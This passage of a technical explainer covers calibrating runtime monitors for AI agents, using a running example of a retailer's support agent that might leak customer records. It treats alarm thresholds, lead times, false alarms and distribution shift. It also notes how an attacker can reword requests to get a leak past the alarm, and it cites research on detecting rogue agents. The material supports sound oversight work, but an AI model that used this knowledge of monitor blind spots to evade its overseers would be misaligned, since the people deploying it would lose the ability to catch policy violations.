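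Angelopoulos and colleagues claim only that the interval between the two probabilities contains a calibrated prediction. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) overstates the theorem by describing the pair as an interval guaranteed to contain the true probability. The theorem also covers a predictor that ignores the scores. With 20 violations among 999 calibration episodes, that predictor returns 20/1,000 and 21/1,000, or about 2%, for every new episode, even one that is almost certain to end in a violation.

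Someone deciding whether to interrupt may prefer a single number. A common formula merges the pair into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the results for a compliant and a violating label. In the example it gives 1/2. The guarantee does not apply to the merged number, although Vovk and colleagues found merged predictions more accurate than those of older calibration methods. Vovk and Petej advise keeping the pair, since the distance between the numbers shows how uncertain the prediction is. If the numbers were as far apart as 1/3 and 2/3, the retailer could conclude that it has too few similar episodes.

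### Why the method has to group episodes

Many calibration methods, of which Platt scaling and temperature scaling are the best known, fit a smooth curve from scores to probabilities instead of using groups. The curve always gives different scores different probabilities. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data. For any such method, the guaranteed error at 95% confidence is at least 0.225 on some distribution.

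If every episode has its own score, the retailer sees only one outcome for each score. Suppose every episode has a 50% chance of a violation. The data would look the same if half the scores always came with a violation and the other half never did, in a pattern too fine to detect. Binning and isotonic regression avoid this problem because they give many episodes the same number, which the retailer can compare with the share of those episodes that had a violation. The theorem concerns the worst distribution, so Platt scaling may still do well on a particular monitor, but the retailer would have to test that instead of relying on a proof. Platt scaling is also less prone than isotonic regression to overfit when labels are scarce.

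The same argument limits what anyone can know about a single episode. The retailer might want an interval for the probability of a violation given everything in the laptop case, including the customer's wording and the supplier's messages, rather than the score alone. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that if such an interval must be valid for every distribution and no exact case ever recurs, its average length has a lower limit that more data does not reduce. By her formula, if every episode had a 50% chance of a violation, a 95% interval would have to be at least 0.95 long on average. If every episode had a 2% chance, it would have to be at least 0.20 long on average, which is ten times the probability.

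Limits on errors in each individual case face the same obstacle. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that a prediction interval for a numerical outcome must have infinite expected length to keep its error limit in each individual case under every distribution. With only an average guarantee, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates, a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25.

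Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to an error limit of 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An overall limit of 0.5% achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. They prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this crude solution. Applying it to false alarms would require at least 199 compliant episodes and a much higher threshold. Protecting a few groups named in advance, such as delivery and refund requests, is far less demanding than protecting every possible group.

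Although no case recurs, the retailer could restart the agent in a simulator from the same prefix 100 times and count the violations. This would estimate the probability of a violation from that prefix to within 0.14. The retailer can't repeat a live case, because the customer and the supplier reply only once.

### A probability that moves with the episode

The retailer can calibrate the score at each step to get a probability of violation that changes during the episode. If each value is the true probability given everything seen so far, the sequence is a *martingale*, like the gambler's wealth in the previous section, which means that its expected next value equals its current value. Suppose the probability of a violation is 10% after step 3. In a fifth of such cases, the retailer learns at step 4 that the supplier asked for customer details, and the probability rises to 42%. In the rest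 it falls to 2%. The average after step 4 is 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. If the average were higher, the 10% after step 3 would have been too low.

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that this property is equivalent to calibration when calibration means that each forecast is calibrated given all the earlier ones, and the sequence ends with the outcome itself, 1 or 0. The retailer can therefore check its forecasts by testing whether the revisions from one step to the next average zero over all episodes. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) bases diagnostic checks on the same property.

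Calibration at each step separately is not enough, because forecasts can still change predictably between steps. A monitor might give informative, calibrated probabilities at step 3 and then report the base rate of 2% for every episode at step 4. The step 4 forecasts are also calibrated, but an episode at 50% after step 3 would predictably drop to 2%.

An alarm sounds at the first high value, so it matters whether the forecasts are calibrated given their own history or only step by step. If they are calibrated given their history, an alarm that sounds when the probability first reaches 50% is right at least half the time, whichever step it comes at. With a base rate of 2%, Ville's inequality also implies that at most 2%/50%, or 4%, of episodes ever reach 50%. Neither guarantee holds if the forecasts are calibrated only step by step. The forecast then tends to be too high at the step where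 it first reaches 50%, so the alarm can be right less than half the time.

Temporal-difference calibration builds the martingale property into training. The usual way to train a predictor is to compare its output at every step with the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning, compares each prediction with the next one and only the last with the outcome:

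loss = Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²

Here f_t is the prediction after step t, the sum runs over all steps before the last step T, and y is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it failed. During training, the later prediction in each pair serves as a fixed target, so the earlier prediction moves towards one based on more information.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti et al., 2026) applied the method to robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm, the method reduced the score from 0.213 to 0.153 for a recurrent network given the model's internal states, and from 0.344 to 0.192 for a network given only the probabilities of the robot's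 actions.

The gains were uneven. For the network that takes internal states as input, the score worsened from 0.148 to 0.163 on one simulated benchmark. On another it improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65, so the probabilities improved while the ranking got worse. The method also has no distribution-free guarantee. A predictor that always gives the same number makes every term except the last one zero, and the network only approximates the best predictor. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore set their alarm threshold with a conformal band. Markov chains, which assume that the next step depends only on the current state, can also provide step-by-step probabilities, but these too depend on the model being right.

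### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Researchers can also prompt a language model agent for a probability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prompted agents after each step for the probability that they would complete the task. The agents worked on HotpotQA, whose questions require looking up several articles, with a limit of six steps, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household, with a limit of 50 steps. The gap in the table is the average stated probability minus the observed success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

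| Agent and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in the episode, when a monitor would have the least time to act. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 forecasts, but the late figures for ALFWorld are based on hundreds of episodes.

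A single figure for the whole episode can hide this drift. When Lin and colleagues pooled all steps for Qwen2.5-32B, the expected calibration error (the average distance between stated and observed frequencies over all bins) was 0.125. Pooling averaged the late overconfidence with an early error in the opposite direction. Isotonic regression on the pooled forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. The retailer should therefore bin its scores separately at each step, even though fewer episodes remain at later steps.

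Part of the explanation is that successful ALFWorld episodes end early, while failing ones run towards the 50-step limit. An episode still going at step 45 has probably failed, whatever the agent forecasts. For Qwen3.5-9B, a simple model given only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own forecasts. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so it tended to be more confident in episodes that it went on to fail. But in the Gemini runs, which were short and similar in length, the step number was no better than chance and the agent's forecasts ranked episodes better.

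Llama's results also show that calibrated forecasts can fail to distinguish episodes with violations from those without. After isotonic regression, its forecasts had a calibration error below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance. The original forecasts ranked the episodes in the wrong order. Isotonic regression cannot reverse an ordering, so it gave every episode nearly the same probability.

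Multiplying an agent's confidence in its individual steps can also give a miscalibrated probability for the whole episode, even if each confidence is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the true chance is zero. In real episodes with Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the success rates of the first 20 steps was 49%, while 62% of episodes got through those steps without an error. A retailer that wants the probability of a compliant episode has to multiply the chances of compliance at each step *given that all earlier steps complied*.

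All these forecasts concern task success. An agent that is overconfident about finishing a task may misjudge its chance of breaking a rule in a quite different way, so the retailer would have to measure that error separately.

### Predicting how long an agent stays safe

A calibrated statement can also be about when a violation will happen. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count the responses a language model generates to a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. They compute a lower bound on this count for each prompt, so that the bound holds for, say, 90% of new prompts. If each response were unsafe with probability 1%, independently of the others, the first unsafe one would be the 100th on average. The 90% lower bound would be 11, because the first ten responses are all safe with probability 0.99¹⁰,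 or 90.4%.

Unsafe responses can be so rare that nobody sees one. At a probability of one in a million, ten responses per prompt will almost never include an unsafe one, and a simple count would suggest no risk at all. Davidov and colleagues treat this as a problem of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with patients who leave a medical trial before the event of interest occurs. Their method has three steps:

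1. Train a model to predict, for each prompt, the time by which a given share of runs will have produced an unsafe response.
2. Choose a maximum number of responses for each calibration prompt in advance, and generate responses until one is unsafe or the maximum is reached.
3. Use the calibration prompts to select the highest predicted share for which the estimated error rate stays within the limit. Prompts that had only a small chance of a long enough run count for more.

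The responses to one prompt may depend on each other in any way, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee then holds with high confidence, after subtracting an allowance for sampling error from the target. With 1,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the formula gives an allowance of at least 0.14, so a target of 90% guarantees at most about 76%. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, not for each one.

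For an agent, the retailer could count steps to the violation instead of responses. An operator given a bound of three more steps would then know roughly how long there is to look at the case. But the second step of the method requires a cut-off that does not depend on what the model produces once the prompt is fixed. If the retailer stops its agent whenever an episode looks dangerous, the cut-off depends on the behaviour the retailer is trying to time, and the guarantee fails. The retailer would need uninterrupted calibration episodes, and for a rule about customers' data it could collect those safely only in a simulation.

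## What longer warning costs in false alarms

A threshold set on compliant episodes limits false alarms but does not guarantee early warning. To get that guarantee, the retailer can apply the same rank argument to violating episodes. It chooses a lead time of L steps and a limit on the share of violations that occur without an alarm at least L steps ahead. A longer lead time gives the monitor less evidence to work with, which leads to more false alarms.

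### A threshold from violating episodes

For each violating calibration episode, the retailer finds the *early maximum*, which is the highest score at least L steps before the violation. In the laptop case, the violation comes at step 5. With L = 1, steps 1 to 4 count and the early maximum is 0.70. With L = 3, only steps 1 and 2 count and it is 0.30. An alarm that sounds as soon as the score reaches the threshold gives at least L steps of warning if and only if the early maximum is at or above the threshold.

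Suppose the retailer has 19 violating episodes and accepts a 10% chance of failing to warn in time. It sets the threshold at the second-smallest early maximum. A new violating episode gets no timely alarm only if its early maximum is below that threshold, which makes that maximum one of the two smallest among all 20 episodes. If the 20 episodes are exchangeable, this happens with probability at most 2/20, or 10%.

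For m violating episodes and a limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest early maximum, with

k = α(m + 1), rounded down

P(no alarm at least L steps ahead) ≤ k/(m + 1) ≤ α

The same counting argument proves the bound for any k, because a new early maximum below the threshold is among the k smallest of the m + 1 early maxima. Ties do not invalidate the bound, because sounding the alarm at the threshold as well as above it can only produce more warnings.

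If k is zero, no score is low enough to serve as a threshold and the alarm must sound in every episode. The minimums are the same as for the limit on false alarms, nine episodes for 10% and 19 for 5%, but violating episodes are rarer. At a base rate of 2%, the retailer would have to label about 950 episodes to find 19. It also needs to know the step at which each violation happened, which a record of final outcomes does not contain. If the labeller marks every violation two steps late, an apparent lead time of three steps is really one.

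This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With 19 independent violating episodes and continuous scores, the true rate of late or missing alarms exceeds 10% for 42% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 22% for about one set in twenty. For 95% confidence in a 10% limit, at least 29 episodes are again needed, and with exactly 29, the threshold is the smallest of their early maxima.

The limit applies only to episodes that contain a violation. If 2% of episodes do, a 10% limit allows violations without timely warning in about 0.2% of all episodes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same conversion for its robot warning system. A retailer that mistakenly applied the 10% limit to all episodes could meet it without any monitor, because only 2% of episodes contain a violation.

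### More notice, lower threshold

The table shows invented early maxima for four of the 19 violating episodes. The other 15 have higher values in every column. In episode A, for example, the scores at steps 1 to 7 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and the violation occurs at step 8.

| Episode | Violation at step | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
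| B | 7 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| C | 9 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D | 6 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| **Threshold** | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **False alarm rate** | | 6% | 31% | 88% |

A larger L removes steps from the end of the stretch that counts, so each early maximum falls or stays the same. The threshold is the second-smallest of these maxima, so it also falls or stays the same. A lower threshold keeps every alarm that the higher one would have raised and may add others, so the false alarm rate rises or stays the same. How fast it rises depends on the scores, and the figures in the bottom row of the table are also invented. In 1,000 episodes with a base rate of 2%, all three thresholds would give timely warning of about 18 of the 20 violations, with 59, 304 and 862 false alarms respectively.

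The retailer may be able to reduce false alarms by training a new monitor for the longer lead time or by letting the threshold change from step to step. But any monitor that meets the limit for L = 5 also meets it for L = 3, because an alarm that comes at least five steps ahead also comes at least three steps ahead. The lowest achievable false alarm rate is therefore at least as high for five steps as for three.

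A retailer that also wants to limit false alarms needs a threshold that meets both requirements. Suppose that, on its compliant episodes, the threshold must be at least 0.62 to keep false alarms under 10%. With L = 1, any threshold from 0.62 to 0.70 works. With L = 3, the threshold must be 0.40 or lower, so none meets both limits. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests candidate thresholds for robots against both kinds of error and returns none if none passes. It counts an alarm at the moment of failure as early enough, which is a lead time of zero. The retailer needs at least one step of warning for an email that nobody can recall. It should choose L, like the monitor, before looking at the calibration scores.

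### When the evidence comes late

The laptop case has only four steps before the violation, so an alarm that responds to the agent's actions cannot come five steps ahead. With L = 5, this episode therefore has no early maximum. If two of the 19 violating episodes are like this, the second-smallest value is lower than any score, and the alarm sounds at the start of every episode. Even then, the alarm meets the five-step requirement in these short episodes only if we count the longest possible warning as timely.

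The same limit holds however many calibration episodes the retailer collects. Let q be the share of violations that come with fewer than L earlier steps, and suppose q is larger than α. If the monitor knows nothing at the start that separates violating episodes from compliant ones, the best it can do for these cases is to sound the alarm in a random share of all episodes before the first step. To keep the miss rate at α, that share must be at least

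1 − α/q

With q = 30% and α = 10%, the retailer would have to interrupt two thirds of its episodes before the agent had done anything. Scoring the customer's first message may help if it already contains signs of trouble.

The longest possible notice can differ by type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification* reports that, on a real robot, failures where the robot got stuck occurred after 3.8 seconds on average, and failed placements after 8.3 seconds. No monitor could give five seconds' notice in the average run where the robot got stuck.

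Steps without evidence are no more use than missing steps. Suppose that in 1,000 episodes the agent opens a customer's record at step 2 in 600, and that in 80 of these a supplier asks for customer details at step 4. In 20 of the 80, the agent pastes the whole record into its reply at step 5. In the other 60 it sends only the order number. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, we can work out the fewest false alarms with which any monitor could catch 90% of the leaks:

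| Lead time | What the monitor has seen | Alarms | Correct | False | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | The supplier's request | 72 of 80 | 18 | 54 | 5.5% |
| 3 steps | The opened record | 540 of 600 | 18 | 522 | 53% |

A better model or more data would not improve these figures, because at step 2 the agent has not yet seen the request that could lead it to violate the policy. The retailer could improve them by changing the agent's workflow, for instance by having it read the supplier's messages before opening the record.

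In *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, Kotla (2026) tried to warn of a tyre's loss of grip in advance by tracking how erratically the slip departed from a model of each driver's habits. The monitor flagged 15.3% of samples but caught none of the 14 incidents. Flagging samples at random at that rate, with one chance per incident, would miss all 14 about one time in ten, so the score may have carried no advance information. Fourteen incidents are too few to tell whether a better score would have caught any.

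### A wrapper with a chosen lead time

The best possible false alarm rate was easy to compute because there were so few situations to consider. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) use small examples of this kind to judge a method for guaranteed lead times. The method wraps a pretrained policy, which here means the trained program that chooses an agent's actions, not a rule the agent must follow. The user sets a lead time and a limit on the rate of unpreempted failures, which are those the wrapper does not warn of in advance. Katz and colleagues prove that this rate stays below the limit for any policy, provided that the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

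A wrapper that warned constantly would satisfy a limit on unpreempted failures, so the proof does not guarantee useful warnings. Katz and colleagues therefore propose a training objective for the wrapper and report near-optimal false alarm rates in small tabular Markov processes, which have few enough states that the optimum is practical to compute. They then tested the objective in more complex simulations, including a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. The optimum is impractical to compute there, so good results support the objective but cannot show how close the false alarm rate is to optimal.

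Katz and colleagues also deliberately broke exchangeability and saw what they call "relatively graceful degradation" in the rate of unpreempted failures. The theorem does not cover that case, so this is only an observation about their simulations. The results also may not transfer from a humanoid robot to a support agent. A robot that is about to fall usually starts to tilt first, and a quadcopter approaches an obstacle over many time steps. A language model agent can go from full compliance to a leak in one email, which would leave the wrapper little to learn from, however well its objective worked.

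### A horizon is not a lead time

Many monitors predict failure within a fixed number of steps, the *prediction horizon* H. Huang and colleagues' monitor, for example, estimates the probability that a run will end in failure within H further steps. The failure may come at the next step, so they warn against reading a horizon of three steps as three steps' notice. H is therefore the greatest distance from failure at which the monitor should react, whereas L is the least notice that the retailer will accept.

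In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, Huang and colleagues label the prefixes ending at steps 17 to 20 as positive and all earlier ones as negative, even if failure was already unavoidable at step 10. A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would not raise an alarm until step 17. If the retailer wanted five steps' notice, the alarm threshold would have to drop to the low scores the monitor had learned to give at step 15, causing false alarms in many compliant episodes.

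A horizon shorter than the required lead time is therefore a bad choice for the retailer. A longer horizon brings the alarm forward, though in Huang and colleagues' tests it did not always catch more failures. Even an unlimited horizon does not guarantee any notice, because the score of a monitor that predicts eventual failure may rise only at the last step. Setting the threshold on early maxima provides that guarantee, whatever horizon the score was trained for.

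### Measuring how early the alarms come

Most experiments don't set a lead time in advance, but measure afterwards how early the alarms came. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the step of the first warning in a failed run. Judging how early that warning was also requires the time of the failure, since an alarm at step 10 gives 30 steps of warning if the failure comes at step 40 but none if it came at step 9.

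Römer and colleagues divide the alarm step by the maximum length of an episode, while Huang and colleagues divide the number of steps left after the alarm by the length of the run. Neither measure takes into account when the harm occurs. In the laptop case, an alarm at step 5 comes after the email has gone, but one of the six steps remains, so Huang and colleagues' formula would give it a lead of 17%. For policy violations, the retailer has to measure the lead by counting back from the violation.

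Which episodes are averaged matters just as much. Suppose two monitors are run on the same ten violating episodes. Monitor A warns six steps ahead in two of them and misses the other eight. Monitor B gives the same two warnings, warns two steps ahead in seven more episodes, and misses one.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average notice in episodes with an alarm | 6.0 steps | 2.9 steps |
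| Average notice in all ten, counting a miss as zero | 1.2 steps | 2.6 steps |
| Share with at least two steps' notice | 20% | 90% |

B is at least as good as A in every episode, but averaging over detected cases makes B look half as good, because a monitor that catches only the easy cases leaves the hard ones out of its average. Römer and colleagues compute detection time this way, and they put it in brackets when a method detects fewer than 40% of failures or clears fewer than 40% of successes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can get a low detection time by raising very few alarms or by flagging every run immediately. Huang and colleagues instead average over all failed runs and count undetected ones as having zero lead. By that measure, one simple anomaly detector that caught every failed run on three benchmarks had an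 average lead of only 4% to 8% of the run.

*StepShield* (2026) measures how quickly detectors catch rogue behaviour in agents, and reports the share of detections that come early enough to intervene. Multiplying this share by the detection rate gives the share of all rogue episodes that are detected in time. But *StepShield* times alarms from the first rogue step and treats any earlier alarm as premature, a sign that the detector is reacting to harmless patterns. A monitor that correctly predicted the leak at step 4 would count as too early. The measure suits detectors of violations under way but would mislead a retailer that wants to prevent violations.

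Römer and colleagues combine earliness and false alarms in one number, timestep-wise accuracy. A detected failure earns 1 − d, where d is the fraction of the episode that had elapsed at the alarm, and a missed one earns nothing:

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ × (average credit over all failures + share of successes without an alarm)

Raising an alarm at the start of every run scores 0.5, as does never raising one, so neither extreme can score well. The results below are averages over five robot tasks for different ways of setting thresholds on the two scores.

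| Alarm sounds when | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores leave a conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% of episode | 0.62 |
| Both scores pass a threshold set separately for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% of episode | 0.65 |
| Either score passes such a threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% of episode | 0.51 |

Earlier alarms came with more false ones here too. Timestep-wise accuracy is highest in the middle row, but it weights failures and successes equally, as if half of all runs failed. If 2% of runs failed, moving from the band to the separate thresholds would catch about four more failures per 1,000 runs and interrupt 186 more successful ones.

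An alarm can also come too early. *PREFAIL* (2026), on robots that lift and place objects, sets a latest point at which intervention still helps and favors alarms as close to that deadline as possible, because a robot stopped too soon loses work it could have finished. Similarly, stopping a support agent at step 4 prevents the leak as surely as stopping it at step 2, and the monitor has more evidence by then. However, *PREFAIL* counts an alarm after the deadline as a false positive rather than a missed failure. If a monitor warned of 60 out of 100 failures in time, warned of 30 too late and missed 10, the usual formula for recall would give 60/70, or 86%, although 40 of the failures came without a usable warning.

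## When deployment differs from the calibration data

The limits on false alarms and late warnings hold only if the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes. When a retailer runs its agent for months, exchangeability can fail in several ways, and each available fix requires information the retailer may not have.

### How a support agent loses exchangeability

A change in the mix of requests can change the overall false alarm rate, even if the agent and the monitor stay the same. In the earlier example, the false alarm rate was 2% for delivery enquiries and 17% for refund requests, and refund requests made up a fifth of compliant episodes. If their share rises to three fifths after Christmas, the overall rate rises from 5% to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 17% = 11%.

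Updating the model also breaks exchangeability, and a retailer that rents its model from a supplier may not know when an update happens. Adding a new tool, such as one for issuing refunds, produces episodes unlike any in the calibration set.

Repeated attempts at the same task make a calibration set look larger than it is. Suppose 200 compliant episodes consist of 20 attempts at each of ten tasks, and all attempts at a task reach the same maximum score. The usual threshold for a 5% limit is the tenth-largest maximum, which here is the score of the highest-scoring task. An episode on a new task exceeds that threshold one time in 11, or 9.1%. Calibrating on one randomly chosen attempt per task would restore exchangeability if the tasks are exchangeable, but a 5% limit would then need at least 19 tasks.

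An attacker can try different wordings until the agent leaks a record without setting off the alarm. The limit on late warnings then no longer holds, because the attacker has selected violating episodes with low scores. The false alarm rate need not change, since it depends only on compliant episodes.

The monitor's interventions also change the data. Suppose the retailer stops every episode that sets off the alarm and later recalibrates only on compliant episodes that ran to the end. All of these have maxima below the old threshold, so the new threshold is lower. With large samples and a 5% limit, the real false alarm rate rises to 9.75% at the second calibration and 22.6% at the fifth.

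### How far the error rate can rise

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. A false alarm is an event. If compliant episodes in deployment are at distance d from those in the calibration set, then

P(false alarm in deployment) ≤ α + d

With α = 5% and d = 0.10, the false alarm rate can be as high as 15%. It reaches that level if a tenth of compliant episodes move from below the threshold to above it. The same argument applies to the limit on late warnings, with d measured on violating episodes.

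The bound is often loose. For the two mixes of requests above, the distance is 0.4 and the limit is 45%, but the real rate is 11%. The retailer can tighten the bound by measuring the distance between the distributions of the episodes' maximum scores instead of the episodes themselves. If a new model writes longer emails but the maximum scores keep the same distribution, d is zero.

A single distance treats all calibration episodes alike, but last week's episodes probably resemble tomorrow's more than last year's do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore give each calibration episode a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Each old maximum counts for a share w_i / (1 + Σw_j), and the threshold is the lowest value at or below which the shares add up to at least 1 − α. They prove that

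P(false alarm) ≤ α + Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i measures how much the joint distribution of all the maxima changes if episode i and the new episode swap places. If the episodes are independent, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between those two episodes. With equal weights and a single old distribution, the excess can therefore be almost 2d, which is worse than the simple bound. The weighted bound is better when some calibration episodes are much closer to the new one than others.

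For gradual drift, the weights can be multiplied by a factor ρ for each episode of age. If the distance grows by at most ε per episode, the excess is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is two percentage points. A smaller ρ reduces the influence of old data faster but leaves less effective data for setting the threshold. A 5% limit requires weights that add up to at least 19, so ρ must be above 0.95.

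A sudden change is harder to handle. If the agent's model changed k compliant episodes ago, the excess is at most ρ^k. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 episodes and 5 points after 300. A retailer that knows the date of the update would do better to discard the old episodes, since 19 new ones are enough for an average guarantee at 5%.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on data about electricity transfers between two Australian states, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 85.2% of the time and weighted ones 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the data, which restores exchangeability, the ordinary intervals reached 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the order of the data. In this test, each true value was known before the next prediction, but a retailer may wait weeks to learn whether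 an episode was compliant.

The bound holds for any data, but the retailer can't compute it without knowing the distances. Barber and colleagues add that if the new case is nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee its error rate without further assumptions.

### Reweighting for a new mix of requests

If only the mix of requests has changed, the retailer can correct for it exactly. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by a *likelihood ratio* w(x), which is the frequency of cases like x in deployment divided by their frequency in calibration. Each old maximum then counts for

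w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x_new))

and the new case's own share goes to infinity, as in the ordinary method. When refunds rise from 20% to 60% of requests, each refund episode gets a weight of 3 and each delivery episode a weight of 0.5. The weighted calibration set then has the new mix, and the 5% limit holds again on average.

Unequal weights make the data less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². With these weights, 160 delivery episodes and 40 refund episodes have an effective sample size of 100, half the actual number of episodes, so the false alarm rate will vary more from one calibration set to another.

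The retailer can estimate the weights without labelling any new episodes, which helps when labels arrive late. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a request is recent rather than from the calibration data, and uses p/(1 − p) as the weight. Strictly, the ratio should compare only compliant episodes, but when 2% of episodes violate the policy, the difference is probably small.

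Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, after resampling the test cases to create a known shift. With a target of 90%, ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time, intervals with the correct weights 90.8%, and intervals with estimated weights 91.0%. The conditions were favourable because there were only five numerical inputs and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. Even so, the other classifier sometimes gave a test case a probability of exactly 1, which would have made its weight infinite, so the researchers capped the probabilities at 0.99.

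The method requires that every kind of case in deployment could also have occurred in calibration, and infinite weights are a sign that this overlap is missing. Suppose only two of the 200 calibration episodes were refunds, and refunds now make up 60% of requests. Each refund then has a weight of 60, and a new one takes 60/260, or 23%, of the total weight. Because this is more than 5%, the threshold for refunds is infinite, and the alarm never sounds for the most common kind of request. If the retailer describes requests by their full text instead of by type, a good classifier may separate calibration requests from deployment requests almost perfectly. It is then hard to tell whether the overlap is missing or the classifier has picked up irrelevant details.

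The method also assumes that the agent responds to a given request as it did during calibration, so it cannot correct for an updated model. Barber and colleagues point out that if nothing has shifted, weights fixed in advance preserve the guarantee, but weights that depend on the data do not.

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same weighting to *label shift*, in which the outcomes change in frequency but each outcome's cases look the same as before. For the retailer, only the base rate would change. A threshold set on compliant episodes would need no correction, because those episodes have not changed, but a calibrated probability would. If the base rate rises from 2% to 20%, the 7.5% that the retailer reported for its top bin should become about 50%.

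### Allowing for a shift of limited size

A retailer that can't describe the shift may still be willing to assume a maximum size for it. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) do this for robots and aircraft in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. They write rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "whenever the box is near the inspector, it moves below the speed limit". During a run, their monitor predicts the rest of the movement and computes a lower bound on how well the run will satisfy the rule. The bound stays valid for any deployment distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution.

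For total variation distance, their formula reduces to the ordinary threshold with a stricter limit, α − d in place of α:

k = (1 − α + d)(n + 1), rounded up

The table shows the result for the retailer's 199 compliant episodes and a 5% limit.

| Assumed maximum shift d | Threshold | Average false alarm rate if nothing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tenth-largest maximum | 5% |
| 0.02 | Sixth-largest | 3% |
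| 0.04 | Second-largest | 1% |
| 0.05 or more | None | 0% (the alarm never sounds) |

If d is at least α, no number of calibration episodes produces a finite threshold. This method therefore cannot correct for the shift of 0.10 in the earlier case, where the limit was 5%.

A small change in the setup can cause a shift of this size. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm carried a box past an inspector. Zhao and colleagues moved the box's starting area by one centimetre along each of two axes and estimated the resulting distance between the distributions of prediction errors at 0.051. Their failure limit was 20%, which left room for the correction, but with a 5% limit no finite threshold would have been possible.

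Estimating d took 800 runs from each set of conditions. A retailer with 800 labelled compliant episodes from the new conditions could calibrate on those and would not need d. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance only to validate their method, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to drone swarms, including one in which a rogue drone causes the shift. They also say that the distance is often not known exactly. If the retailer guesses it, the guarantee holds only when the actual shift is no larger than the guess, and an attacker who adapts has no reason to stay within that limit.

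### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Another approach is to learn from errors as they happen. *Adaptive conformal inference*, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaces the fixed level α with a level α_t that changes after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

For the retailer, err_t is 1 if compliant episode t set off the alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. The threshold for the next episode is the usual one for level α_t, so a false alarm raises the threshold and a quiet episode lowers it slightly. With α = 5%, one false alarm offsets 19 quiet episodes.

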